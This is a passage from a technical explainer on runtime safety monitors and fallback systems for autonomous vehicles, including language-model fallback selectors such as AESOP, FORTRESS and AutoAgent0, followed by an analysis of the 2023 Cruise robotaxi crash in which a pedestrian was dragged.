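The Anomaly Monitor looks for scenes unlike the training data. When it finds one, the car is designed to switch from the neural networks to a simpler perception system. This system groups lidar points into clusters and fits fixed-size shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. In the test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The monitor flagged the unusual posture, the car stopped, and the system recorded the scene. After the team retrained the perception network on the recording, the network recognised the person, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

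The second result shows only that the network had learned a scene it had already seen. A better test would be someone lying in a different position or partly under a blanket. Retraining also makes the ordinary planner responsible again for braking for the person, without help from the monitor.

The team tested the monitors separately but has not yet tested the switch to the simpler perception system. That system recognises people by their likeness to an upright cylinder, so it might detect someone lying on the road as an object but not as a person. The Anomaly Monitor also departs from the original Simplex idea, because it is a neural network and no easier to verify than the networks it checks.

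### A guarantee against unseen obstacles

Synergistic Redundancy has a narrower aim than the cage. It is meant to guarantee that the car will brake for an obstacle that the planner's perception has failed to detect. Its safety layer uses a geometric method to group lidar points into objects and doesn't try to classify them. The layer applies the brakes if the car is on course to hit an object that the planner's perception has missed.

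The method is simple enough for Bansal and colleagues to work out when it must succeed. With the lidar in their simulator, it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x (both in metres) if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

A taller obstacle is detectable from further away. The car's speed must then be low enough for it to stop within the detection distance. With braking a, delay L and available distance D, the highest safe speed is

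v = −aL + √((aL)² + 2aD)

This is the earlier switch rule solved for speed. With the same figures of 5 m/s², 0.5 seconds and 15 metres, it gives 10 m/s.

For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, such as the back of a sedan, detection is certain from 21 metres. Bansal and colleagues subtract a 0.1-metre margin, assume braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, and get a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. The delay is optimistic, since their detector's slowest run took 0.038 seconds and brakes also need time to respond. The last column shows the limits with the slower reaction and gentler braking of the earlier example.

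| Obstacle | Certain detection from | Limit with their figures | Limit with 0.5 s and 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing person, 1.6 m | 44 m | 92 km/h | 67 km/h |
| Back of a sedan, 0.75 m | 21 m | 64 km/h | 44 km/h |
| Mattress lying flat, 0.25 m | 8 m | 38 km/h | 24 km/h |

For the guarantee to cover mattresses, the car could drive no faster than 24 km/h. Fog lowers the limit further because it absorbs the laser light. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, the limit falls to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog. The sedan's limit would drop from 64 km/h to roughly 20 in haze and 6 in dense fog.

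The guarantee has other conditions. The obstacle must be static or moving away, too wide to fit between adjacent laser beams, and outside the lidar's blind spot near the car, unless other sensors cover that area. The laser beams must return from the first thing they meet, and data must travel between the two layers without loss or delay.

In simulation, a car driven by Baidu's Apollo software approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s, starting 10 to 100 metres away. Each of the 80 combinations of speed and distance was run ten times. When the planner's perception was made to miss the vehicle, the safety layer did as well as braking fully from the start, provided the speed was below 17.71 m/s. That is the best possible result, since some combinations left too little room for any car to stop. Above that speed, the car still stopped in some runs, partly because false alarms had made it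 brake early.

The safety layer doesn't intervene if the planner has detected the obstacle, even when the car is about to hit it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. The planner may have chosen to hit the deer rather than swerve into another car, and the safety layer cannot check whether that choice is right.

This restriction excludes some serious failures. The researchers chose missed obstacles because their earlier survey found a confirmed or suspected one in every fatal crash that involved driving automation. The Tempe crash fits that description poorly, because Uber's system had detected the woman but predicted her path wrongly. A layer that checks only for missed obstacles would probably have found no fault. She was also crossing the road, and the guarantee does not cover crossing obstacles.

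### Less needless braking and shared faults

A checker without lane information has to brake for any obstacle that might be in the way. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce needless braking by letting the safety layer and the planner exchange information. When the safety layer rejects a plan, it sends the planner the obstacle's location and lets it try again. The safety layer brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe. If a mattress were lying in one lane of a wide road, the planner could then change lanes instead of stopping.

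The safety layer also uses lane detection from the planner to sort obstacles into zones. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest. This makes the car less cautious, but it also means that errors in lane detection can now cause the safety layer to fail. If a mattress in the car's lane is placed in an adjacent one, the car will only release the throttle.

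Bansal and colleagues calculate how much protection the exchange costs. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault makes the car unsafe directly, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle-detection fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If both detectors fail, the probability of unsafe behaviour is:

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer
- f₁ with a safety layer that uses only its own data
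- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with a safety layer that also uses lane detection

If each probability is 0.5, these come to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.625. Sharing lane data therefore halves the protection in this case. If only obstacle detection fails, the probability is zero with either safety layer.

The paper also proves that the safety layer must not use data from any stage that feeds the planner's obstacle detector. If both use the same software to clean up the lidar data, and that software deletes the mattress, the planner will fail to detect it and the safety layer may too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault defeats two protections that were supposed to be separate.

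Lane detection is allowed because it neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. But functions that meet that definition can still share a source, as in the team's simulation, where one neural network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. A fault in a shared part of that network could make both fail at once, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

Even a few shared faults can greatly reduce the benefit of a second layer. Suppose the planner's perception misses one obstacle in 1,000, and so does the safety layer. If the two fail independently, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if 1% of the planner's misses have a cause that also defeats the safety layer, such as a dark surface that reflects too little laser light, the rate rises to about 11 in a million.

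A second copy of the same software would give even less protection, because it would make the same mistakes. It helps if the safety layer uses a different method or a different sensor from the planner. But in both designs the safety layer depends on lidar, which the planner also uses, and the papers assume that the sensors work. The layers should also run on separate hardware, on separate processor cores or in isolated virtual machines, so that a software crash cannot stop both. In the 2022 simulations, they ran on the same computer.

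### Safe commands that ruin the trip

Under a checker of this kind, a stop counts as a success. A delivery van that brakes behind a mattress and waits there all day meets every safety requirement, even though it makes no deliveries. The checker also doesn't catch planner mistakes unrelated to collisions, such as missing an exit.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether the car can complete its trip as well as whether it is driving safely. A trip has a goal, checkpoints to pass, areas to avoid and a fuel budget. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead. It accepts the command only if, at every step, the car keeps a safe distance from other vehicles and the edge of the road, and can still complete the trip. Otherwise, the car switches to a fallback that follows the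 lane and slows down.

The monitor was tested in a simple highway simulator with a deliberately faulty planner. The planner skipped checkpoints, entered restricted areas or wasted so much of the budget that the car could no longer finish. Each method was tested in 108 runs.

| Method | Trips completed | Faults detected | Restricted-area violations | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
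| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Trip monitor, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Trip monitor with prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The zero for Simplex is unsurprising, since that version had no information about checkpoints or restricted areas. The trip monitor without prediction called the fallback 30 times per run, but the car completed no more trips than it did with no monitor, because the monitor often acted when the trip could no longer be completed. With the predictive monitor, the car completed 52% of trips when the monitor looked one step ahead, 72% with four steps, and 73% with eight, so looking beyond four steps added little. In a smaller test of 36 runs with a pretrained neural network as the planner, the monitor raised completion from 28% to 75%.

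The monitor also rejected good commands in runs without faults: 1% of them when it predicted one step ahead, 11% with six steps and 2% with eight. This uneven pattern may be due to chance, because the completion rates in that test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests as few as six runs per setting.

Of the 30 trips that still failed with the predictive monitor, 24 involved a driving safety failure, such as getting too close to another vehicle. Detection was late or absent in only nine. The car had activated its fallback, which was to follow the lane and slow down, in all 30 trips, but 21 of them were in dense traffic, where this was often not enough to recover.

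## Language models that choose the fallback

The safety layers in the previous designs respond to most alarms by braking. Whether a car should stop, pull over or drive on depends on what is happening around it, and the UMass and Nissan car could make such choices only for classes of obstacle that engineers had listed. Newer designs use a large language model to choose, because it has learned from text across the internet and can assess scenes that no engineer foresaw. But the model takes seconds to answer, and the car keeps moving in the meantime.

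### Familiar objects in misleading scenes

Researchers use the term "semantic anomaly" for a scene in which every object is familiar but the combination or setting changes what an object means. For example, a truck ahead may be carrying unlit traffic lights. The camera software correctly recognises the truck and the lights, but a car that treats the lights as signals may brake for a junction that doesn't exist. A billboard with a picture of a stop sign can cause a similar mistake.

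Pixel-level detectors miss these scenes because they flag only pixels that fit no known class. Every pixel of a traffic light on a truck fits the class "traffic light" well, so its anomaly score is low. The scene is unusual because the lights are on a truck, and the score for a single pixel doesn't measure that relation. Hodge and colleagues argue more generally that detection must cover the context of a scene as well as the statistics of the sensor data.

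### AESOP: a fast check and a slow judgement

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that splits the problem between two models.

An object detector first describes the scene in words, such as "traffic light on a truck". A small language model turns this description into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The software then compares the new embedding e with stored embeddings e_i from earlier, uneventful trips. The simplest anomaly score uses the closest match:

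s = −max_i (e_i · e) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If the closest match to an ordinary junction has a similarity of 0.95 and the closest match to the loaded truck has 0.80 (invented figures), the truck gets the higher anomaly score.

The check raises an alarm when an observation scores higher than 95% of ordinary observations, so it also flags about 5% of ordinary ones. At ten checks a second, that would be about 1,800 flagged ordinary observations an hour, although many would come from the same few scenes.

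The alarm starts a larger language model, which receives the description and a list of possible fallbacks. The model either picks one of them or decides that the anomaly is harmless. This second step makes the frequent alarms tolerable, because most of them should end with the vehicle continuing its trip.

### Keeping every fallback within reach

While the larger model is still running, the vehicle could drive past the place where it should have stopped. AESOP prevents this with model predictive control, in which the controller calculates a path over the next T time steps, carries out the first step, then calculates again.

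AESOP's controller calculates several paths at once. One continues the trip. Each of the others ends in a recovery region, a set of states in which the vehicle can remain indefinitely, such as being parked in a lay-by. If the model may take up to K steps to answer, the fallback paths must share the same commands u during that time:

u_i(t + k) = u_j(t + k), for all fallbacks i and j and for k = 0, …, K

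The fallback paths separate only after the model's answer is due, so the vehicle can still reach whichever region the model picks. In ordinary driving, the vehicle follows the trip path, which shares only its first command with the fallback paths. After an alarm, it follows the shared part of the fallback paths until the answer arrives.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when the alarm sounds. A lay-by begins 60 metres ahead and a suspicious object lies 80 metres ahead, so the car has two fallbacks: pulling into the lay-by or stopping in its lane. The model may take 4.3 seconds to choose between them. At a constant speed, the car would cover 64.5 metres in that time and miss the lay-by. It would then need 28 metres to stop at 4 m/s², but the object would be only 15.5 metres away. If the car instead slows at 2 m/s² from the moment of the alarm, it covers 46 metres and is travelling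 at 6.4 m/s when the answer arrives. The lay-by is still 14 metres ahead, and the car could stop in about 5 metres, so both fallbacks remain available.

A slower model makes this method much less attractive. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average when Sinha and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. With that delay, the car in the example would stop after 7.5 seconds, 4 metres short of the lay-by, and block the lane for another 11 seconds.

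Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle reaches the chosen region within T + 1 steps of the alarm. The proof assumes that at least one fallback is reachable at the start, that the controller predicts the vehicle's motion correctly, and that the language model's answer arrives within K steps. It also assumes fixed limits on where the vehicle may go, so it doesn't cover cases where another driver takes the space in the lay-by first. The proof also doesn't cover whether the model chose the right region.

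### AESOP's tests on drones and a simulated car

The team tested the complete system only on drones. In 500 simulated flights with a delay limit of 1.5 seconds, AESOP always reached the landing site the language model chose. A controller that planned a fallback only after the model answered succeeded in 15% of flights, and one that kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23%. The comparison shows how much the delay matters, but a flight counted as a success even if the model chose a poor landing site.

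The team then tested a real drone that had to land on a red box. If another drone was already there, it could land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone. The drone diverted correctly in both variants of this test. When a keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, the language model dismissed it and the drone landed as planned. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average over 500 trial queries, twice the limit in the simulation. The researchers set the limit for the real drone at 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of the queries, so about one answer in 20 would arrive too late for the proof to apply. No answers were late in these flights, and the paper leaves how to handle late answers for future research.

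The larger model can also make the wrong choice. On text descriptions of scenes that an air taxi might meet, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning failed to call for a fallback in 11% of the dangerous anomalies and called for one in 10% of the harmless ones.

For cars, Sinha and colleagues tested only anomaly detection, using images from the driving simulator CARLA. The anomalies were stop signs on billboards and trucks carrying traffic lights. Balanced accuracy averages the share of anomalies detected and the share of ordinary images correctly classified as ordinary.

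| Method | Anomalies detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, on the object detector's features | 40% | 13% | 64% |
| SCOD, an uncertainty score for the object detector | 40% | 6% | 67% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step from the image | 89% | 10% | 90% |
| AESOP's check with the Mistral model | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| The same check on routes missing from its stored data | 96% | 19% | 89% |

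The two conventional detectors missed most of the anomalies, which fits the argument about familiar objects. AESOP's result depended on object descriptions that the researchers had corrected by hand. With the object detector's own descriptions, accuracy fell to about 70%. The detector often described an ordinary stop sign in the simulator as "an image of a stop sign", which is also the correct description of the billboard.

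The last row shows that the check flagged 19% of ordinary images in a new district. A version that compared images directly flagged 57%, because it reacted to unfamiliar scenery as well as to unfamiliar meanings.

### FORTRESS: preparing fallbacks in advance

In AESOP, engineers specify the recovery regions. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which finds these regions during the journey. An engineer supplies only a general strategy, such as "vacant road shoulders". From time to time, a model trained on images and text marks suitable places in the camera image, and the software converts these to map coordinates and stores them.

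A second model lists about ten ways in which things could go wrong, such as "near human" or "high temperature". FORTRESS uses these to judge places it has never encountered before. It calculates the distance d between the embedding of a place's description and the embedding of each failure mode φ, where d is 1 minus the cosine similarity. A place x is unsafe if the following value is above zero:

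θ_φ(x) = Δ_φ − d(x, φ)

The software sets the threshold Δ_φ so that nearly all descriptions from past safe operation lie at least that far from the failure mode. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.60 for "worker injury", a description of a ladder at a distance of 0.70 would count as safe, and a description of a person on a ladder at 0.45 would count as unsafe. Neither a person nor a ladder is a hazard alone, so a list of forbidden objects would miss the combination.

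When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, a planner looks for a path to a stored goal, keeping the path's maximum θ as low as possible. If every path to that goal crosses an unsafe place, the planner tries another goal.

Ganai and colleagues tested FORTRESS's safety judgement on written descriptions of road scenes and on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. On the road scenes, the best version of FORTRESS identified 83% of unsafe descriptions and 98% of safe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model that judged each description directly, identified 88% of the unsafe descriptions and 85% of the safe ones. On the robot data, the best version of FORTRESS identified 82% of unsafe cases and 98% of safe ones, compared with 100% and 70% for o4-mini. In both tests, FORTRESS raised fewer false alarms than o4-mini but missed more hazards.

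The best version also changed between tests. The OpenAI embedding model that led on road scenes, with a balanced accuracy of 90%, dropped to 66% on the robot data, where a Qwen model led, so a developer would have to know beforehand which one to install.

The planning tests again used drones. In simulation, FORTRESS produced safer and more successful landing plans than an adapted version of AESOP. The team also flew it on a real drone that landed on model buildings. On the drone's small computer, judging safety took 0.011 seconds and planning the path took 1.28 seconds on average. Finding goals took 5.8 seconds, but the drone did that before any alarm.

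Those times leave less margin on a road. A car at 15 m/s travels 19 metres while the planner works and 87 metres while the model looks for goals, so the car may have passed a shoulder marked as vacant, or the shoulder may have become occupied, before the software has stored it. Ganai and colleagues acknowledge that FORTRESS handles only stationary goals and avoidance zones of fixed size, and they name merging into moving traffic as future work.

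### AutoAgent0: admitting or rejecting a manoeuvre

*AutoAgent0* (2026), from researchers at UCLA and three other US universities, uses a language model during full drives by a simulated car. An existing driving network proposes trajectories, and a rule-based verifier scores them. If the verifier rejects them all, the language model receives the camera view and the reasons for the rejection, then picks one of 15 recovery manoeuvres. These include waiting, creeping forward, reversing, and using the next lane to pass an obstacle. Other software tries different distances and speeds for the chosen manoeuvre, and the verifier scores each version. After a rejection, the language model can choose again, making at most three choices in total.

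The score is:

score = NC × DAC × VRU × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK) / 12

If any of the first three factors is 0, the trajectory scores 0. NC is 0 if the car would collide within the checking period, and VRU is 0 if it would come too close to a pedestrian. DAC is 1 if the trajectory ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 on the shoulder, and 0 off the road. The terms in brackets reward time to collision (TTC), progress (EP) and ending near the centre of a lane (LK), each from 0 to 1. The verifier accepts a trajectory that scores at least 0.43.

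Under this formula, a trajectory that comes too close to another vehicle, so that TTC is 0, can still score 7/12, or 0.58, and pass. A trajectory that ends on the shoulder beside a lane of normal width is more than 1.5 metres from the lane's centre, so LK is 0. Its best possible score is 0.5 × 10/12, or 0.42, and the verifier rejects it, even though FORTRESS would send a car to the shoulder.

The checking period is also short. For a car starting from a standstill, the NC check covers the next 1.5 seconds for vehicles and 3 seconds for pedestrians. Using the next lane to pass a mattress takes about 6 seconds. If an oncoming car is 60 metres away and approaching at 14 m/s, the two cars are still about 35 metres apart after 1.5 seconds, so the check would not block the manoeuvre.

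During the manoeuvre, further guards check new sensor data for hazards and lack of progress, and they can make the car brake or plan again. These checks are narrower than the verifier's full check.

If no manoeuvre meets the verifier's threshold, the car brakes as a last resort. According to *AutoAgent0*, this braking doesn't have to meet the threshold and "does not carry the same admission assurance".

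### More completed routes, and some new collisions

The main test, Fail2Drive, has 200 routes in CARLA, half of them with unusual events such as animals crossing or a wall painted to look like a road. The car succeeds on a route if it finishes without a collision, traffic violation or timeout. The table shows what each part of the system added to the driving network SparseDriveV2, with Anthropic's Opus 5 as the language model.

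| Configuration | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier, braking after a rejection | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With corrected object data as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well (full system) | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with the simulator's true object data | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Most of the safety gain comes from the verifier and the better object data. The recovery manoeuvres get more cars to their destination, but they nearly triple the collision rate, because a car moving past an obstacle is more likely to hit something than a stationary one. A stricter verifier reduces collisions, but fewer cars reach their destination. In a smaller test of 34 routes, a threshold of 0.84 eliminated collisions, but 12 cars ran out of time.

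The system also improved two other driving networks on Fail2Drive. On NavSafe-∞, a second benchmark with more realistic images, it raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6%, but the comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0.

*AutoAgent0* also tested an adapted AESOP on 160 of the Fail2Drive routes. It succeeded on 48.8% of them, compared with 63.8% for the driving network alone and 83.8% for AutoAgent0. The adapted AESOP did worse than the network alone because it intervened so often that the car made little progress. Giving it the same 15 manoeuvres raised its success rate to 61.3%. A rival team built this version of AESOP, gave it smaller models and ran each route once, so the results are weak evidence against the original. They do suggest that a design that works for a drone with open landing sites may work poorly on a blocked street.

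None of the three projects tested a real car on a road. For Fail2Drive, the AutoAgent0 team trained extra detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles on sensor data, including lidar, from CARLA, the simulator used in the test, so the system's perception was better prepared for the test than for an unfamiliar street.

### Answers that arrive while the world stands still

In the Fail2Drive tests, the simulator paused whenever the car requested a recovery manoeuvre from the language model. The median response time was 4.7 seconds for Opus 5, 4.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 8.9 for Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model running on local hardware. A real car moving at 10 m/s would travel 47 metres in 4.7 seconds, and the full system called for recovery about 20 times per kilometre on these difficult routes. *AutoAgent0* warns that its results do not show that the system would protect a car during a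 real delay of that length.

AESOP's controller addresses this problem and AutoAgent0's verifier addresses a different one, so a road vehicle would probably need both. Combining them would be difficult because AESOP's controller can keep a few known stopping places within reach, but AutoAgent0 generates its manoeuvre only after the alarm. The controller would have no finished path to keep available while the model runs.

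The models also misread scenes. On one route with a vehicle blocking the way, Qwen3.5-9B repeatedly misjudged how the vehicle was moving, where the road was clear and which side to pass on. It switched between creeping and swerving, and the run ended with a collision and a timeout. GPT-6 Astra also misjudged the vehicle's motion, but it chose to brake and wait, which gave it time to correct the mistake and pass safely. Across all 200 routes, the car averaged 0.210 collisions per route with Qwen, 0.145 with Opus 5 and 0.125 with Astra.

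### Checking a manoeuvre against the wrong scene

The verifier can catch a bad choice of manoeuvre only if its list of objects is right. If the list omits a pedestrian, a path through that person can get a perfect score. Using the true object data (last row of the table) raised the success rate by 7 percentage points and reduced collisions by about a quarter. The car still had 0.110 collisions per route, so correct object data do not guarantee that an admitted trajectory is safe. The rules still depend on forecasts of how other road users will move, and they cover only the next few seconds.

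AutoAgent0 also has an optional module that lets a language model keep or delete an object from the list of objects when the camera and lidar disagree about it. This removes ghost obstacles that would otherwise stop the car. But if the model confidently dismisses a real mattress as a ghost and then recommends driving on, the verifier no longer has the mattress in its data. This is a common-cause failure, because the same mistake causes both the model's choice and the check on it to fail.

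AESOP has a similar weakness because its fast check and slow judgement both start from the same description of the scene. If the object detector reports only "traffic light" and leaves out the truck, the description matches thousands of ordinary junctions, so the fast check doesn't flag the scene and the system never queries the larger model.

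## The wrong response after a collision (Cruise, 2023)

An autonomous car can make an accident worse if it misjudges what happened and chooses the wrong fallback. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and almost immediately drove on with her underneath. Its software had detected the collision but started the response programmed for a different kind of collision.

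Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise paid for both. In a commentary for Stanford CIS (2024), Bryant Walker Smith warns that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that much of its analysis is missing from the public copy. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merges the two documents into one timeline and recommends assuming that both show Cruise in the best possible light.

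### The collision in the next lane

The Cruise car and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

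| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Software commands braking and steering |
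| 0 | 18.6 | Cruise car hits her |
| 0.23 | – | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | Car stops |
| 1.83 | – | Car moves off again |
| 3.8 | – | Traction control reacts to a spinning wheel |
| 5.8 | – | Software detects mismatched wheel speeds and begins a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | Car comes to rest |

The Cruise car's software failed to recognize the Nissan's impending collision with the woman as an exceptional situation. Almost two seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for the Nissan and the woman were already consistent with a crash. But the planner checked only whether either path conflicted with the Cruise car's own, so nothing triggered the car to slow down.

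Exponent calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. The woman landed in the Cruise car's lane at that same moment, which left no time to recognise her. Braking when the Nissan hit her would have left much more room, because the Cruise car was still about 23 metres from where it struck her. At 17.6 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² stops in about 10 metres. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's crash. Its published figures don't seem to support this, although the redacted pages may contain a reason.

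### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

The car had tracked the woman for 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. As she tumbled over the Nissan, the software recognised her only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. The car braked because it detected that the space directly ahead was occupied, but it had no reliable track of the object there and had not identified it.

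When the bumper touched her, a separate collision detection system registered the contact. To determine which side of the car had been hit, the system used the object tracks from just before the impact. Those tracks depended on lidar, and at such close range the car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors. They could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The track therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and the system recorded a side impact.

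In Tempe, the car's system repeatedly reclassified a pedestrian and discarded her earlier positions each time. Classification mattered much less here, because Cruise's collision system treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible pedestrian. The system therefore responded as though the car might have hit a person, but it was wrong about where that person was.

### The rule that moved the car

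According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's response to a collision depended on the other road users involved, the location of the impact and its apparent severity. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. A frontal impact with a possible pedestrian would have led to an emergency stop. The software rated a side impact as less severe and called for an "outermost lane stop", in which the car looks for a place to stop at the edge of the road. Cruise had designed this manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic.

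The car was already in the outermost lane, with only a bike lane between it and the kerb, so it met the location requirement without moving. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the spot. The car set off 0.05 seconds after stopping.

Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause of this movement and the map error a contributing factor. Correcting either error would presumably have kept the car still that evening. But correcting only the map would not protect someone hit in an inner lane, because the car would still drive towards the kerb even with an accurate map.

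The car's second movement lasted seven seconds and covered about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet (30 metres) to find a place to stop. This one stopped sooner because the woman's body resisted its motion and one wheel turned at a different rate from the others. According to Luu, who published notes on the investigation, the software misclassified the mismatch as a failed wheel-speed sensor. The fault triggered what Exponent calls an immediate stop, but the car took another three seconds to come to rest. Koopman considers this consistent with a fault response that slows the car gradually.

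The car stopped because of a monitor for mechanical faults, not because it had detected a person. Its left wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time the car dragged her. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them.

### A precondition for moving

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car detected the collision, selected a response according to its rules, and carried it out as designed. The response was wrong because the car had misidentified where the impact occurred. The car then pulled over without checking that nobody was underneath or touching it, which is necessary for pulling over safely.

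The side-impact label could not replace that check. The software based it on a track built when most of the woman was out of the lidar's view, and the view did not improve once she was under the car. But the software also had evidence that a pedestrian it had followed for half a minute had disappeared within a few metres of the car, and that the car had then hit something that might be a person. A rule that kept the car still until someone had accounted for the missing pedestrian would have worked with the same sensors.

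Koopman proposes that a car must not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be under the car. Even Exponent, which thinks most drivers could not have avoided hitting the pedestrian, says an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman's condition would also delay a car that had hit a plastic bin, but collisions are rare enough to make such false alarms tolerable.

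### When staying put is worse

Smart Cities Dive describes complaints about stranded Cruise vehicles almost from the start of the service in summer 2022, and accusations that they interfered with emergency vehicles. Koopman suspects that this criticism encouraged Cruise to have its cars move quickly after a collision.

In some places, staying still after a collision is more dangerous than moving. If another vehicle scrapes a robotaxi in the fast lane of a freeway and the robotaxi stops there, the next driver may hit it at full speed. A car stopped on a railway crossing or beside a burning vehicle should also move if it can, unless someone may be underneath.

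The choice depends on the probability p that someone is trapped, the harm H of dragging that person, and the expected harm S of staying. If moving is otherwise harmless, the car should stay whenever

p × H > S

As an invented example, suppose dragging a person counts as 1,000 units of harm, and blocking a slow city lane for a minute counts as 1. The car should stay stopped if the chance that someone is trapped is above 0.1%. If staying stopped on a freeway has an expected harm of 50 units, the threshold there rises to 5%. When a car has just lost track of a pedestrian and hit a possible person, the chance that someone is trapped would be above both thresholds. Staying stopped at this junction would also have done little harm, because the speed limit was 25 mph and the Nissan had already stopped in the next lane.

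### What the remote staff saw

Contractors staffed Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona. Within seconds of the impact, the car sent them a three-second video of the collision with sound. By Koopman's timeline, they were connected to the car's cameras and microphones within five seconds, when it was already dragging the woman. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one operator saw the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator to verify this. Cruise's chief operating officer instead wrote, in a message quoted in Luu's notes, that the car had moved before the remote operators connected.

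On either account, no operator could have prevented the car from setting off, because it neither asked for approval nor waited for a connection. To stop it partway, an operator would have had to understand the scene and send a command within a few seconds, far less time than Le Large and colleagues' simulated operator needed. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote assistance. The video showed the collision, so an operator would probably have seen enough to keep the car still.

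A bystander called emergency crews, who arrived about eight minutes after the impact. They used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff not to move the car while the crews freed the woman. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever called emergency services, and he recommends that remote staff do so whenever they suspect an injury.

The operators' knowledge was also slow to reach the rest of the company. Cruise's incident team first labelled the crash a minor collision and did not raise it to the highest category until two hours after the impact. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer who had looked at the remote assistance data posted the first company-wide message saying that the car had moved forward after its first stop. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been under the car, he said he believed so.

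### Recall, suspension and closure

On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision detection software on 950 vehicles. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. As with Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, this shows that the update handles an accident the engineers already knew about. The recall report does not explain how the new software decides when to stay still, so it is unclear whether the software checks for people under the car or only locates impacts more accurately.

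Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At a rate of one such collision per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one collision in five million miles would be about 39%. At one per 100 million, it would be about 5%. A single crash cannot establish the rate, but it fits the more frequent end of the range better.

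California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. One reason, according to Cruise, was that the company had failed to disclose the second movement and the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video at the meetings but did not point out the dragging. Connection problems probably disrupted the video in three meetings. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, but it had not interviewed the regulators.

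Journalists saw a video that ended at the impact. Cruise's press team kept telling them the car had stopped immediately, even after senior members of the team knew that it had moved again. The company's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, also left out the dragging.

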